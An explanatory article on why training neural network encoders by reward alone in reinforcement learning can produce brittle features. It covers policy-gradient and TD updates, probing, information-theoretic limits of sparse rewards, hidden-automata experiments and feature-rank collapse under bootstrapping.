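# Why training on reward alone gives neural networks brittle features

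## What does it mean to train a network's features by reward alone?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network, which lets it work from raw input such as camera images or the screen of a video game. The network must learn which action to take and how to turn thousands of pixel values into a smaller set of quantities, called features, that are useful for choosing actions. It usually learns both from the score alone, and a number of researchers have argued that the score is a poor signal for learning features.

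### An agent in a maze

Imagine a maze on a screen, viewed from above. At each time step the agent receives the image, which includes a marker for its own position, and moves up, down, left or right. The situation at step $t$ is the state $s_t$, the move is the action $a_t$, and the number that comes back from the environment is the reward $r_t$. In this maze the reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 at every other step. An episode runs from the start to the exit, or until time runs out. (A first-person view would make the problem harder. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, points out, an image of a door could belong to many different places, so the picture would no longer settle the state.)

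What the agent has to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an exit 15 steps away is worth 0.86 and one 17 steps away is worth 0.84. The reward is 1 either way, so only this small difference favours the shorter route.

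A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under that policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. For an agent that knows its way through a maze, $V$ is high near the exit and falls with distance along the corridors, regardless of the distance through the walls. So a network that estimates $V$ well from pixels, in mazes it wasn't trained on, must extract something like path length from the image, even though its training included no path labels.

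### The encoder, the head and the gradients

The network can be divided into an encoder and a head. In the notation of *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025), the encoder $\phi$ turns the observation $o_t$ into a vector of features $x_t = \phi(o_t)$. The head turns $x_t$ into action probabilities or a value estimate. For images, the encoder usually consists of convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns wherever they occur. Where the encoder ends is partly a matter of choice. Some researchers count only the convolutional layers and others count everything below the output, so two papers that disagree about "the features" may be referring to different layers.

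Training adjusts each weight in the direction that improves some objective, and the gradient gives that direction. If $L$ is the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and $\theta_\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_\phi} L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}\,\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial \theta_\phi}.$$

The first factor is the gradient passed back through the head, so the encoder changes only in ways that would move the head's output towards a lower loss. No term in the expression measures whether $x_t$ is a good description of the maze. Training is end to end when this gradient flows from the output to the pixels, and it is reward-only when every loss that sends a gradient into the encoder is based on task reward.

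Two kinds of loss do most of the work. A policy-gradient method changes the policy directly. In the form that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give, the update after action $a_t$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $b(s_t)$ a baseline, commonly a learned estimate of $V(s_t)$. The gradient on the right points towards weights that make the chosen action more likely. The bracket decides how far to go, and in which direction: a return above the baseline makes the action more likely, a return below it less so. One lucky episode can reinforce a wrong turn along with the right ones, and only averaging over many episodes sorts them out.

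Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains a value estimate instead:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1}) - V_\theta(s_t)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_t).$$

The target, $r_t + \gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1})$, contains the network's own estimate for the next state. Using estimates to train estimates is called bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait for the full return. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the full return requires the whole episode, while the TD target is available at every step.

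Suppose the maze is a single corridor, all estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent keeps its estimates in a table that it overwrites with each new target. The first time the agent reaches the exit, the estimate for the last cell becomes 1. Each later run spreads value one cell further back, so the second run sets the cell before it to 0.9 and the third sets the one before that to 0.81.

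In a neural network, changing the estimate for one cell also changes the estimates for others, including those that serve as targets. The update nevertheless treats the target as a constant. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that TD learning is therefore not gradient descent on any objective, and that it can diverge with neural networks. So if a TD-trained network ends up with poor features, the cause may be bootstrapping rather than the reward, and a different way of learning from the same reward might have avoided the problem.

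Which of these gradients reach the encoder depends on the design. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Atari games from the screen, has only a head for $Q$, so its encoder learns from the TD loss alone. An actor-critic agent has a policy head (the actor) and a value head (the critic). Mnih and colleagues typically shared every layer except the outputs, so the encoder receives the sum of both gradients. They also added a bonus for keeping the policy random, to discourage it from settling too early. That bonus is not built on reward, but it carries no information about the maze, so calling such agents reward-only is only slightly inaccurate.

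A third design lets the critic alone train the encoder. The agent in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) blocks the actor's gradients before they reach the shared convolutional layers. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) reports that this became standard practice in most later work of this kind. But the 2019 agent also learns to reconstruct its input image, so it is not an example of reward-only training.

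These differences show up in the features. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents on a maze much like the one above, shown as pixels from overhead, with six two-way choices on the way to the goal. One agent used DQN and the other used PPO, a popular policy-gradient method. The networks were identical up to the output, and both learned to solve the maze. The researchers then measured how similar the features were for different pairs of positions.

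The DQN agent learned similar features for positions that a symmetry of the maze made equivalent, such as matching spots in mirror-image branches. The PPO agent learned similar features for positions with the same best move. Overlap between the two groupings cannot explain the PPO result, because only 5% of the pairs that share a best move are also equivalent by symmetry. A third agent learned values like DQN, but only from its current policy's own experience, like PPO. Its features also grouped positions by symmetry, so the difference between DQN and PPO does not come from how they gather data.

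The PPO encoder also received gradients from a value head, but the policy's gradients evidently had more influence on its features. Most of the detailed evidence comes from this one maze, though Halvagal and colleagues found the same broad pattern in a pole-balancing task and in the game Pong, using a cruder proxy for symmetry. The same reward produced different features under two different losses, which is reason to be wary of general claims about what reward teaches a network.

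### The two drawbacks

In the introduction to *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021) write that learning visual features and policy together, end to end, had been standard practice since the first Atari results, and that its simplicity is appealing. But they see two problems with relying on reward to learn the features. The features are hard to learn when reward is sparse, meaning zero at almost every step, and the reliance on reward "can narrow their utility to a single task".

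In the maze, an untrained agent wanders and seldom finds the exit, so its reward is almost always zero. The encoder processes thousands of images with hardly any reward to indicate which details matter. Suppose the agent does master the maze, and the designers then move the reward from the exit to a key in one corner. Nothing in the earlier training required the encoder to register keys, so it may have discarded that information or kept it only by accident.

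This is plausible but remains a hypothesis. Stooke and colleagues offered the two drawbacks as motivation for training the encoder on a different signal, and their experiments mostly compare the scores of agents trained in the two ways. Echchahed and Castro go further, writing that end-to-end methods become less data-efficient and generalise worse as environments grow more complex, but they also say this in their introduction as motivation for their survey, not as a finding.

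Each drawback is a causal claim with competing explanations. An agent that never reaches the exit will fail however good its features are, because it has no experience of success to learn from. A low score under sparse reward is therefore poor evidence of poor features. Better evidence comes from examining the features themselves, or from holding the agent's experience fixed while changing the training signal. Narrow features might also result from training on too few mazes, from bootstrapping, or from a network too small to keep information it does not need. The claim that reward-only training can narrow features is nearly impossible to refute, but experiments can settle how often it does so and by how much compared with other training methods.

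### Three meanings of "brittle"

Calling features brittle invites confusion, because the word covers three failures that have different tests and perhaps different causes.

An agent may fail on new levels. A level is one generated instance of an environment, here one maze with its own walls and colours, and the reward still waits at the exit. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim as policies that work in unseen situations and do not overfit their training environments. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training before the test. The usual procedure, which *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) follows, is to train on a limited set of levels and test on held-out levels drawn from the same distribution. The generalisation gap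 is then

$$\text{gap} = \text{average return on training levels} - \text{average return on held-out levels}.$$

A gap near zero is a good result only if the first term is high, because an agent that fails in every maze also has a gap of zero.

Failure under a new reward is different, because the old policy is expected to fail. If the reward moves from the exit to the key, the policy will keep heading for the exit. Researchers therefore test whether the features still help. They freeze the encoder, train a new head on the new reward, and compare its progress with that of a network trained from scratch. This is a test of transfer, a term that also covers changes in the rules of the environment, such as doors that open only in one direction.

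The remaining failure is plasticity loss, which the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as a decline in a network's ability to adapt quickly to new targets. *AltNet* (2025) counts a network as having lost plasticity if further training cannot improve it as effectively as it would a freshly initialised one. The problem can arise even when the maze and reward stay the same, because a TD learner's targets change whenever its estimates do.

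One measurement, due to Lyle and colleagues and described in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), takes the trained network and sets it to fit

$$y(x) = b + \sin\big(10^5 \cdot f_{\theta_0}(x)\big),$$

where $f_{\theta_0}$ is a randomly initialised network of the same kind and $b$ a constant offset. The target is jagged and arbitrary on purpose, so that success depends on the capacity to learn and owes little to what the network already knows. Other researchers use "plasticity" for the ability to generalise, so papers under the same heading may be measuring different things. The precise cause of the loss is unknown, according to *AltNet*.

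A network can have one of these failures without the others. An agent trained on a vast supply of mazes might handle every new layout even though its features don't represent keys. An encoder might represent everything a new task needs even though its weights have become nearly untrainable. It would still score perfectly on the test with a frozen encoder and a fresh head, because that test never updates the encoder.

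### Looking inside with probes

Scores alone do not show what the features contain. For that the common tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes the frozen features as input and learns to predict some property of interest. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(W x + b),$$

where $x$ is the feature vector, $W$ and $b$ are the only things that training adjusts, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. In the maze one could collect features for several thousand images, label each image by whether there is a wall to the agent's left, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. As *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) explains, no gradient passes from the probe into the network, so the measurement leaves the network as it was. Simple probes are popular for a good reason: a large one might work out the answer for itself from features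 that barely contain it.

An accuracy of 90% for the wall probe means little without a comparison, a point Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method in language processing. Probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights, because a random encoder still passes on much of its input. The probe's score on an untrained encoder is therefore the natural baseline for any claim that reward put the information there. Another control is to shuffle the labels and see how well the probe does by memorisation alone. A low score is ambiguous too, because the information may be absent or, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, present in a form that the probe is too simple to extract.

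A high probe score, even with all the right controls, doesn't show that the network uses the information. The probe and the policy head use the features $x$ separately, so a probe might decode wall colour perfectly even if the policy head doesn't use it. Belinkov reports an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues built training data where a property was of no help in the network's task, and found that a probe could learn to predict the property anyway. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between available information and causal use as well established. Showing use requires an intervention, such as altering the part of $x$ that encodes the wall colour and checking whether the agent's moves change.

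This limitation matters more for some questions than for others. A probe can mislead when the question is why an agent fails in an unfamiliar maze, because the policy may rely on something other than what the probe found. Probes are better suited to judging whether the features could serve a new reward, because they test what information is available, and a new head can use information that the old one ignored. Some evidence supports using probes this way. Echchahed and Castro describe work by Zhang and colleagues, who trained linear probes to predict the reward in a state and the action an expert would take there, and found that the probes' accuracy correlated strongly with how well agents performed using the same features.

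## How much can a rare reward teach a network?

Under the update rules, the maze agent's encoder gets no information about the task until the agent first reaches the exit, however many images it has processed.

### Before the first reward

A policy-gradient update multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ by $G_t - b(s_t)$. If no episode has earned a reward yet, every return is zero. Once the baseline has settled at zero too, the product is zero, and the chain rule passes that zero back to every weight in the encoder. The same thing would happen if every episode returned 7, because the baseline would settle at 7. A baseline that hasn't settled does make individual updates non-zero. But when all returns are equal, it multiplies the gradients of all actions in a state by the same number, and these cancel on average:

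$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The encoder's weights then wander in no particular direction.

TD learning does no better. If all rewards and value estimates are zero, the TD error $r_t + \gamma V_\theta(s_{t+1}) - V_\theta(s_t)$ is zero at every step. A newly initialised network outputs small random values, so its first TD errors do send gradients into the encoder. But those gradients only pull the network's arbitrary guesses towards each other and towards zero. They carry no information about the exit, and many such updates may even harm the features.

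The policy gradient can be tiny even when the agent has some chance of reaching the reward. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions in each and the only reward at the far end. If the action that leads onwards has a probability below 1/4 in every state, then in a long enough chain the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For $H = 600$ that is below $10^{-71}$. This is the exact gradient, averaged over every possible episode, and an estimate from sampled episodes would almost always be zero.

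Suppose the maze has just 20 two-way choices, and only one sequence of turns reaches the exit. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sequences, so a random policy succeeds about once in a million episodes. After a million episodes, there is still a 39% chance that it has never succeeded.

A single success changes the agent's behavior only slightly. Suppose an agent has one adjustable number per choice, all starting at even odds, and a step size of 0.1. The first success raises the probability of each correct turn from 50% to about 51.2%. Over 20 turns, that multiplies the success rate by 1.64, to about one in 640,000. A bigger step would speed up learning, but would also reinforce accidents more strongly on tasks that involve luck.

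Yes-or-no rewards also have a flat region late in training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that all policies that always succeed have the same expected reward, so the objective does not favour any of them. If the maze reward were undiscounted, an agent that always reached the exit by memorising wall colours would receive no gradient towards a better strategy.

### Counting the bits

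Information theory gives a rough limit on how much a reward can teach. If an episode succeeds with probability $p$, a yes-or-no reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half of the episodes succeed and about 0.08 bits when 1% do. At 1%, a success is worth 6.6 bits, but each of the 99 failures is worth only 0.014, because failure was nearly certain anyway. In the maze with 20 choices a million random episodes supply about 21 bits at most, and it takes 20 bits to pick out one sequence among $2^{20}$.

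The essay *bits per sample* compares this with supervised learning, where a correct label carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so labels for harder questions carry more information. By that measure, one demonstration of the right route through the maze would supply about as much information as a million attempts. The essay adds that rare successes make the gradient noisy, because most batches of episodes contain none and the occasional batch with one produces a sudden large update.

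Some evidence suggests that the success rate matters in practice. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, show that $H(p)$ and three other measures of the training signal all peak at 50%. They steered two language models towards that rate on coding tasks by starting some attempts partway through earlier ones. The models matched the baseline's best score in 29% and 43% fewer steps.

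The bit counts are upper bounds. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) derives the bound for policy gradients. Write the update from one episode $\tau$ as

$$g = A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau),$$

where $A$, the advantage, is the return minus the baseline. Given the training so far, the second factor depends on what happened in the episode and not on the unknown reward rule $R$. Only $A$ depends on $R$, so the update cannot carry more information about $R$ than $A$ does:

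$$I(g; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A).$$

An agent may learn much less than this. If its initial policy never earns a reward, $A$ is always zero and has no entropy, so the agent learns nothing. Thinking Machines also cautions that the limit of about one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that learns to predict its observations could extract far more information from the same episode.

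The bound also doesn't limit how far the weights move. The single number $A$ multiplies a vector with one entry for every weight, so one reward can change the whole encoder. The reward sets the sign and size of that change, but the direction depends on what the agent happened to do, so the encoder can easily learn accidental features.

A graded reward can carry more information than a yes-or-no reward. Ten equally likely scores would carry 3.3 bits instead of 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the difference on a task where a network draws a box around an object in a photograph. The graded reward is the overlap between the drawn box and the correct one, while the yes-or-no rewards record only whether that overlap exceeds a threshold, either 0.5 or 0.75. By the loosest standard, all the networks did about equally well, drawing acceptable boxes roughly 78% of the time.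 By standards stricter than their own threshold, the networks with yes-or-no rewards fell behind, and more attempts per image did not close the gap. The graded version also used a different training objective, so the reward may not explain all of the difference. Still, if lost information were the cause, we would expect the shortfall to begin just above each threshold, as it did.

Frequent rewards are not necessarily informative. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant to every reward makes a sparse reward dense without helping the agent tell good actions from bad. The negative of the distance to the goal, by contrast, makes the reward dense and informative. They propose measuring

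$$I(A; Z \mid S),$$

where $A$ now stands for the action, $Z$ for the return that follows and $S$ for the state. This is the average number of bits that an action reveals about the return. For a random policy in the maze with 20 choices it is about a millionth of a bit per step. A reward can have high entropy while this quantity is close to zero, if the outcome is uncertain but hardly depends on what the agent does.

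These amounts are all small compared with the information in an image. A greyscale picture of 84 by 84 pixels, at one byte per pixel, holds 56,448 bits before compression. A million episodes at a 1% success rate supply at most about 81,000 bits of reward, less than two such pictures. But most of a picture's bits don't help the agent choose what to do. At a junction it needs only one bit, left or right, and most of the others describe wall textures and corridors it has already left, or repeat the previous frame. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues similarly that reward supplies far fewer bits than prediction does, but that they are "precisely targeted".

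*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that so few bits can be enough because, over repeated attempts, whatever matters for the reward correlates with it and everything else averages out. The evidence comes from language models that had useful features before reward training, so it shows that a few bits can redirect existing features, which is much easier than building them from pixels.

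### Finding reward and learning from it

The agent with 20 adjustable numbers has no encoder, yet it needs about a million episodes to find the exit. Better features would not solve this exploration problem, which is the difficulty of reaching any reward at all. Once the agent starts receiving rewards, the feature problem is whether training turns them into useful features.

Some remedies for poor exploration don't involve features. According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, algorithms that explore systematically solve the long chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. A simpler change can also work for value learners. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* proves that Q-learning, a form of TD learning, becomes tractable on goal-reaching tasks if each action carries a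 small penalty, or if the value estimates start from suitable numbers. With a penalty and estimates that start at zero, anything the agent has tried soon looks worse than anything it hasn't, so it keeps trying new things. The penalty is the same everywhere, so it contains no information about where the exit is. It doesn't help a policy-gradient agent that always runs out of time, because all the agent's returns fall by the same amount.

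Many tasks are also easier than the maze with 20 choices. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) finds that many environments can be solved by estimating how well each action turns out when all later actions are random, then looking at most a few steps ahead. The amount of experience needed grows exponentially only with the number of steps of lookahead, which is usually much smaller than the length of the task.

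Researchers can study the feature problem separately by keeping the reward and changing how the encoder learns from it. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, used a random controller to collect episodes in environments with a single goal. In one version, they labelled each step with the discounted reward that followed within 64 steps and trained an encoder to predict that label from the image. Standard agents, including PPO, learned significantly better with the resulting features. The encoder learned from the same sparse reward, but through an ordinary prediction loss instead of a policy gradient or bootstrapping. The method still depends on exploration, because the encoder has nothing to predict unless the random controller sometimes reaches the goal.

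Capone (2026) reports a starker contrast in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*. One network, the speaker, looks at examples of a rule that transforms coloured grids and emits eight symbols. A second network, the executor, must apply the rule to a new grid using only those symbols. When the speaker learned to interpret the grids from the reward for the executor's success, the pair solved 1.7% of new three-step rules. When Capone instead trained the speaker's visual layers separately, without the reward, and froze them, the pair solved 15.8%.

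Speakers that received the executor's full error gradient also did much worse when they had to learn vision through the symbols, at 7.7% against 19.1%, so reward was not the only cause. For each kind of speaker, the figure for learning vision through the symbols comes from only two runs, but the gaps are large.

Capone also found a failure specific to training on reward. When training mixed rules of all lengths from the start, the rewarded speaker drifted towards sending nearly the same message whatever it saw, and the executor learned to ignore the message. Changing the message then no longer changed the reward, so the policy gradient vanished, even though the pair still earned some reward.

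### Hidden automata

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measures the feature problem most directly. The tasks are finite automata, simple machines that move between a few states as symbols come in. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5; otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent receives every symbol but never the state. Its only reward is 1 at the end of the episode if the machine is in an accepting state, which for parity means an even number of 1s.

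The symbols determine the state, so the agent only has to compute and remember it. Its features here are the hidden values that a small recurrent network keeps as memory and updates with each new symbol.

Because the automaton is known, Allchin can compute the best achievable success rate. If $V(q,r)$ is the chance of a successful finish from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, $c$ is the probability that the agent controls a step, and $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows symbol $a$, then

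$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-c)\,\mathbb{E}_a\,V(\delta(q,a), r-1),$$

where $V(q,0)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. Dividing the agent's success rate by this optimum gives a score on which 1 is perfect play. A linear probe then tests whether the features contain the state. Its result is a probe gap, the probe's accuracy minus that of always guessing the commonest state.

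Exploration is not an obstacle in parity, because a random player wins half of its episodes and the reward therefore carries its maximum of 1 bit. Perfect play wins 75% of episodes, because the agent sets the count right whenever it controls the last symbol and wins half of the remaining episodes by luck. Relative to perfect play, random play scores 0.67. The network's design is not an obstacle either. When Allchin trained the same kind of network on the correct states, it predicted them with 100% accuracy, even in episodes four times as long as the training episodes.

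It did much worse when trained on reward. The table compares A2C, a basic actor-critic policy gradient, with PPO. Each was tested with two ways of assigning credit, either giving every step the full final reward or giving earlier steps a discounted share. In the "Mod 3" task, the symbols spell a binary number, and the agent wins if the number is divisible by 3. Each figure is an average of five runs with a 95% confidence interval.

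| Training | Parity: score | Parity: probe gap | Mod 3: score | Mod 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.15 ± 0.12 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |

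A2C learned nothing about parity, and its features contained no trace of the state. PPO learned part of it from the same reward, so the optimiser accounts for some of A2C's failure. PPO also used a better method of estimating advantages, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. For comparison, agents trained with an extra loss to predict the true state reached probe gaps of 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on mod 3.

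More training helped on only one task. With five times as much training, A2C's score on mod 3 rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe gap rose from 0.02 to 0.34. Neither measure changed on parity.

Allchin partly explains why parity is so hard despite having only two states. A single random symbol makes an even and an odd finish equally likely, so until an agent learns to react to the symbols, a choice affects the reward only if the agent also controls every later step. With 20 steps to go, the chance of that is $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million again. The last choice does matter, but which symbol is right depends on the parity. If the network has not stored the parity, 0 and 1 are equally good on average, so the reward gives it little signal to learn from. The argument describes a bottleneck early in training, but learning is still possible, as PPO's partial success shows.

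Replacing 3 with larger divisors gives the automaton more states to track. PPO had a larger budget in these runs. With a divisor of 3, its probe gap was 99% of that of the agents trained to predict the state. This fell to between 52% and 61% for 5, 7 and 9, and to 31% for 11. Networks trained on the correct states were perfect for every divisor.

On the two smaller tasks, a more informative reward worked about as well as training directly on the hidden state. Allchin used reward shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step for some function $\Phi$ of the state. As Hlynsson and Wiskott explain, adding this term doesn't change which policies are best. With the optimal value $V$ as $\Phi$, the probe gap reached 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod 3. So reward can teach a network the hidden state, provided the reward arrives at every step and depends on that state.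 But computing this reward requires knowing the hidden state, which designers seldom do.

Prediction without labels gave mixed results. Training the network to predict the emitted symbols added nothing on parity or mod 3. The environment draws about half of those symbols at random, independently of the state. Allchin then gave the agent an extra observation that revealed the state 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. On the task with divisor 5, this raised the score from about 0.50 to 0.90 and the probe gap from about 0.17 to 0.38. Also training the network to predict the extra observation raised them to 0.93 and 0.47. Most of the improvement came from the observation itself rather than the prediction loss, whose contribution was larger in episodes longer than those in training.

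Low scores did not reliably indicate missing features. On a task where the agent had to end with the sequence 1000, it played badly, scoring only 0.41, even though the state could be read from its features (probe gap 0.62). Across the nine tasks with clearly poor play, probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65.

The hard tasks tended to be permutation automata, in which no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state. This means that reading a symbol never erases information about the previous state. Parity is an example, but a machine that records only whether the last symbol was 0 doesn't qualify, because each symbol overwrites the previous state. To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained PPO agents on each. A task failed the probe test if the probe recovered, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing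 the most common state. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, compared with 20 of the other 50. More flexible probes changed the result very little.

These proportions depend on how the sample was put together, and the automata are small. In most of the failures the agent also earned little reward, with a median score of 0.48. Only 2 of the 106 reached 0.85, so high reward without the matching features was possible but rare. Outside the generated sample, the checksum on retail barcodes is a permutation automaton, and PPO's features contained almost no information about its state. The seven automata that Allchin derived from records of real processes, such as hospital billing and loan applications, were not permutation automata, and agents learned all seven.

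## What happens to the features when reward is rare?

In a game where reward is rare, a TD learner can make millions of updates towards targets close to zero before it first scores. Researchers have studied the effect on its features mainly by counting how many independent directions those features use.

### Two ways of counting

Suppose we run a network on $n$ screens from a game and stack the feature vectors, usually those of the last hidden layer, as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$ measure how far the rows extend along $d$ perpendicular directions. If every screen produces the same features, only one singular value is nonzero, and a linear head must assign every screen the same value.

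Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effective rank, which is the smallest number of directions that make up 99% of the total ($\delta = 0.01$):

$$\text{effective rank} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\right\}.$$

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what they call the feature rank. They divide the singular values by $\sqrt{n}$, so that the result doesn't depend on the number of screens, and count those above a fixed cutoff $\varepsilon$:

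$$\text{feature rank} = \left|\left\{i : \sigma_i/\sqrt{n} > \varepsilon\right\}\right|.$$

The two measures can disagree. The table uses a cutoff of 0.02 for the feature rank (Lyle and colleagues used 0.01).

| Singular values (after dividing by $\sqrt{n}$) | Effective rank | Feature rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 0.05 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.01, 0.001, 0.00005 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, the two largest values make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 2, but all three exceed 0.02, so the feature rank is 3. In the second row, all three values are a thousand times smaller. Their proportions are the same, so the effective rank is still 2, but the feature rank falls to zero. Effective rank can therefore fail to show that a network's features are shrinking toward zero. Feature rank, on the other hand, can rise when only the scale of the features changes. If a network multiplied its features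 by ten and divided the weights of its head by ten, it would compute exactly the same values but could have a higher feature rank.

### How bootstrapping wears features down

Kumar and colleagues first trained DQN agents offline, only on recorded play. On Atari games, the effective rank fell after an initial period of learning, until only 20 to 100 of the 512 directions were active, and scores usually fell too. Four times as much data did not prevent the decline. When agents played while they learned, more gradient steps per game step made the rank collapse earlier and lowered the scores. On three of the simpler robot-control tasks, however, more gradient steps raised the rank.

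This collapse doesn't require rare reward, since it also occurred in Asterix and Seaquest, where points come often. Kumar and colleagues tested possible causes one at a time. They restarted the network from new random weights before each round of fitting, and the effective rank still collapsed, so accumulated damage to the weights was not the explanation. The rank also collapsed when they held the policy fixed, which ruled out the agent's changing behavior. When they instead trained the network to predict the actual returns of the recorded episodes, the rank rose and levelled off.

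The two cases had the same rewards and differed only in whether the targets contained the network's own estimates, so this collapse came from bootstrapping rather than from reward itself.

Kumar and colleagues trace it to a bias in gradient descent. In deep networks, directions that are already strong grow much faster than weak ones. With fixed labels this bias is often useful, because it favours simple solutions. With bootstrapping, each simplified network supplies the targets for the next, and the losses compound. In one of their mathematical models, a round of fitting turns the current value estimates $Q_k$ into

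$$Q_{k+1} = A\,(R + \gamma P Q_k),$$

where $R$ lists the rewards, $P$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and $A$ shrinks some components of the target more than others.

In a simplified version without discounting or movement between states, suppose $A$ keeps 90% of one component and 50% of another in each round. Without any reward, ten rounds leave 35% of the first component and 0.1% of the second. If the reward adds one unit to each component before every round, they settle at 9 and 1 instead. Bootstrapping shrinks the components and reward partly restores them, but a rare reward restores very little. This calculation is about values, not features, but a similar balance applies to the rank of the features in the second model that Kumar and colleagues analyse, a deep network without nonlinearities. Fitting lowers the rank, while rewards and transitions can raise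 it.

A low rank can hurt because the features can no longer express the right answer. Kumar and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld where they could calculate the optimal values exactly. They tried to fit those values with a new linear head on the learned features, and the error grew as the rank collapsed. In a variant whose inputs made the positions easier to tell apart, the rank barely dropped and the error shrank.

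### When the reward is always zero

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out how TD learning shapes features over time. They start with a table of values and very small learning steps, for which

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = R - (I - \gamma P)V.$$

If the reward is always zero, TD learning shrinks the initial value estimates toward zero, but some patterns in them shrink faster than others. Each eigenvector of $P$ is a pattern of values across the states. Replacing each state's value with the average over its possible next states multiplies the whole pattern by a factor $\lambda$. After TD learning for time $t$, a fraction $e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda)t}$ of the pattern remains. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $t = 10$, a pattern with $\lambda = 1$ keeps 90% of its size, while one with $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps 0.6%.

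Patterns with $\lambda$ close to 1 change little from one step to the next. In the maze, such a pattern might be high in the left wing and low in the right, because the agent seldom crosses between them. So the estimates come to reflect which positions are close together, even if the agent has never reached the exit. Learning from full returns doesn't have this effect, because every pattern then fades at the same rate, $e^{-t}$.

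The benefit doesn't last, since the slow patterns fade too. What happens to the features depends on the head. A network with a single value head can output zero by shrinking the head's weights. The gradient reaches the features through those weights, so the features then simply stop changing. If there are many heads with fixed random weights, the features have to shrink instead. In the limit of infinitely many heads they follow

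$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I-\gamma P)}\,\Phi_0.$$

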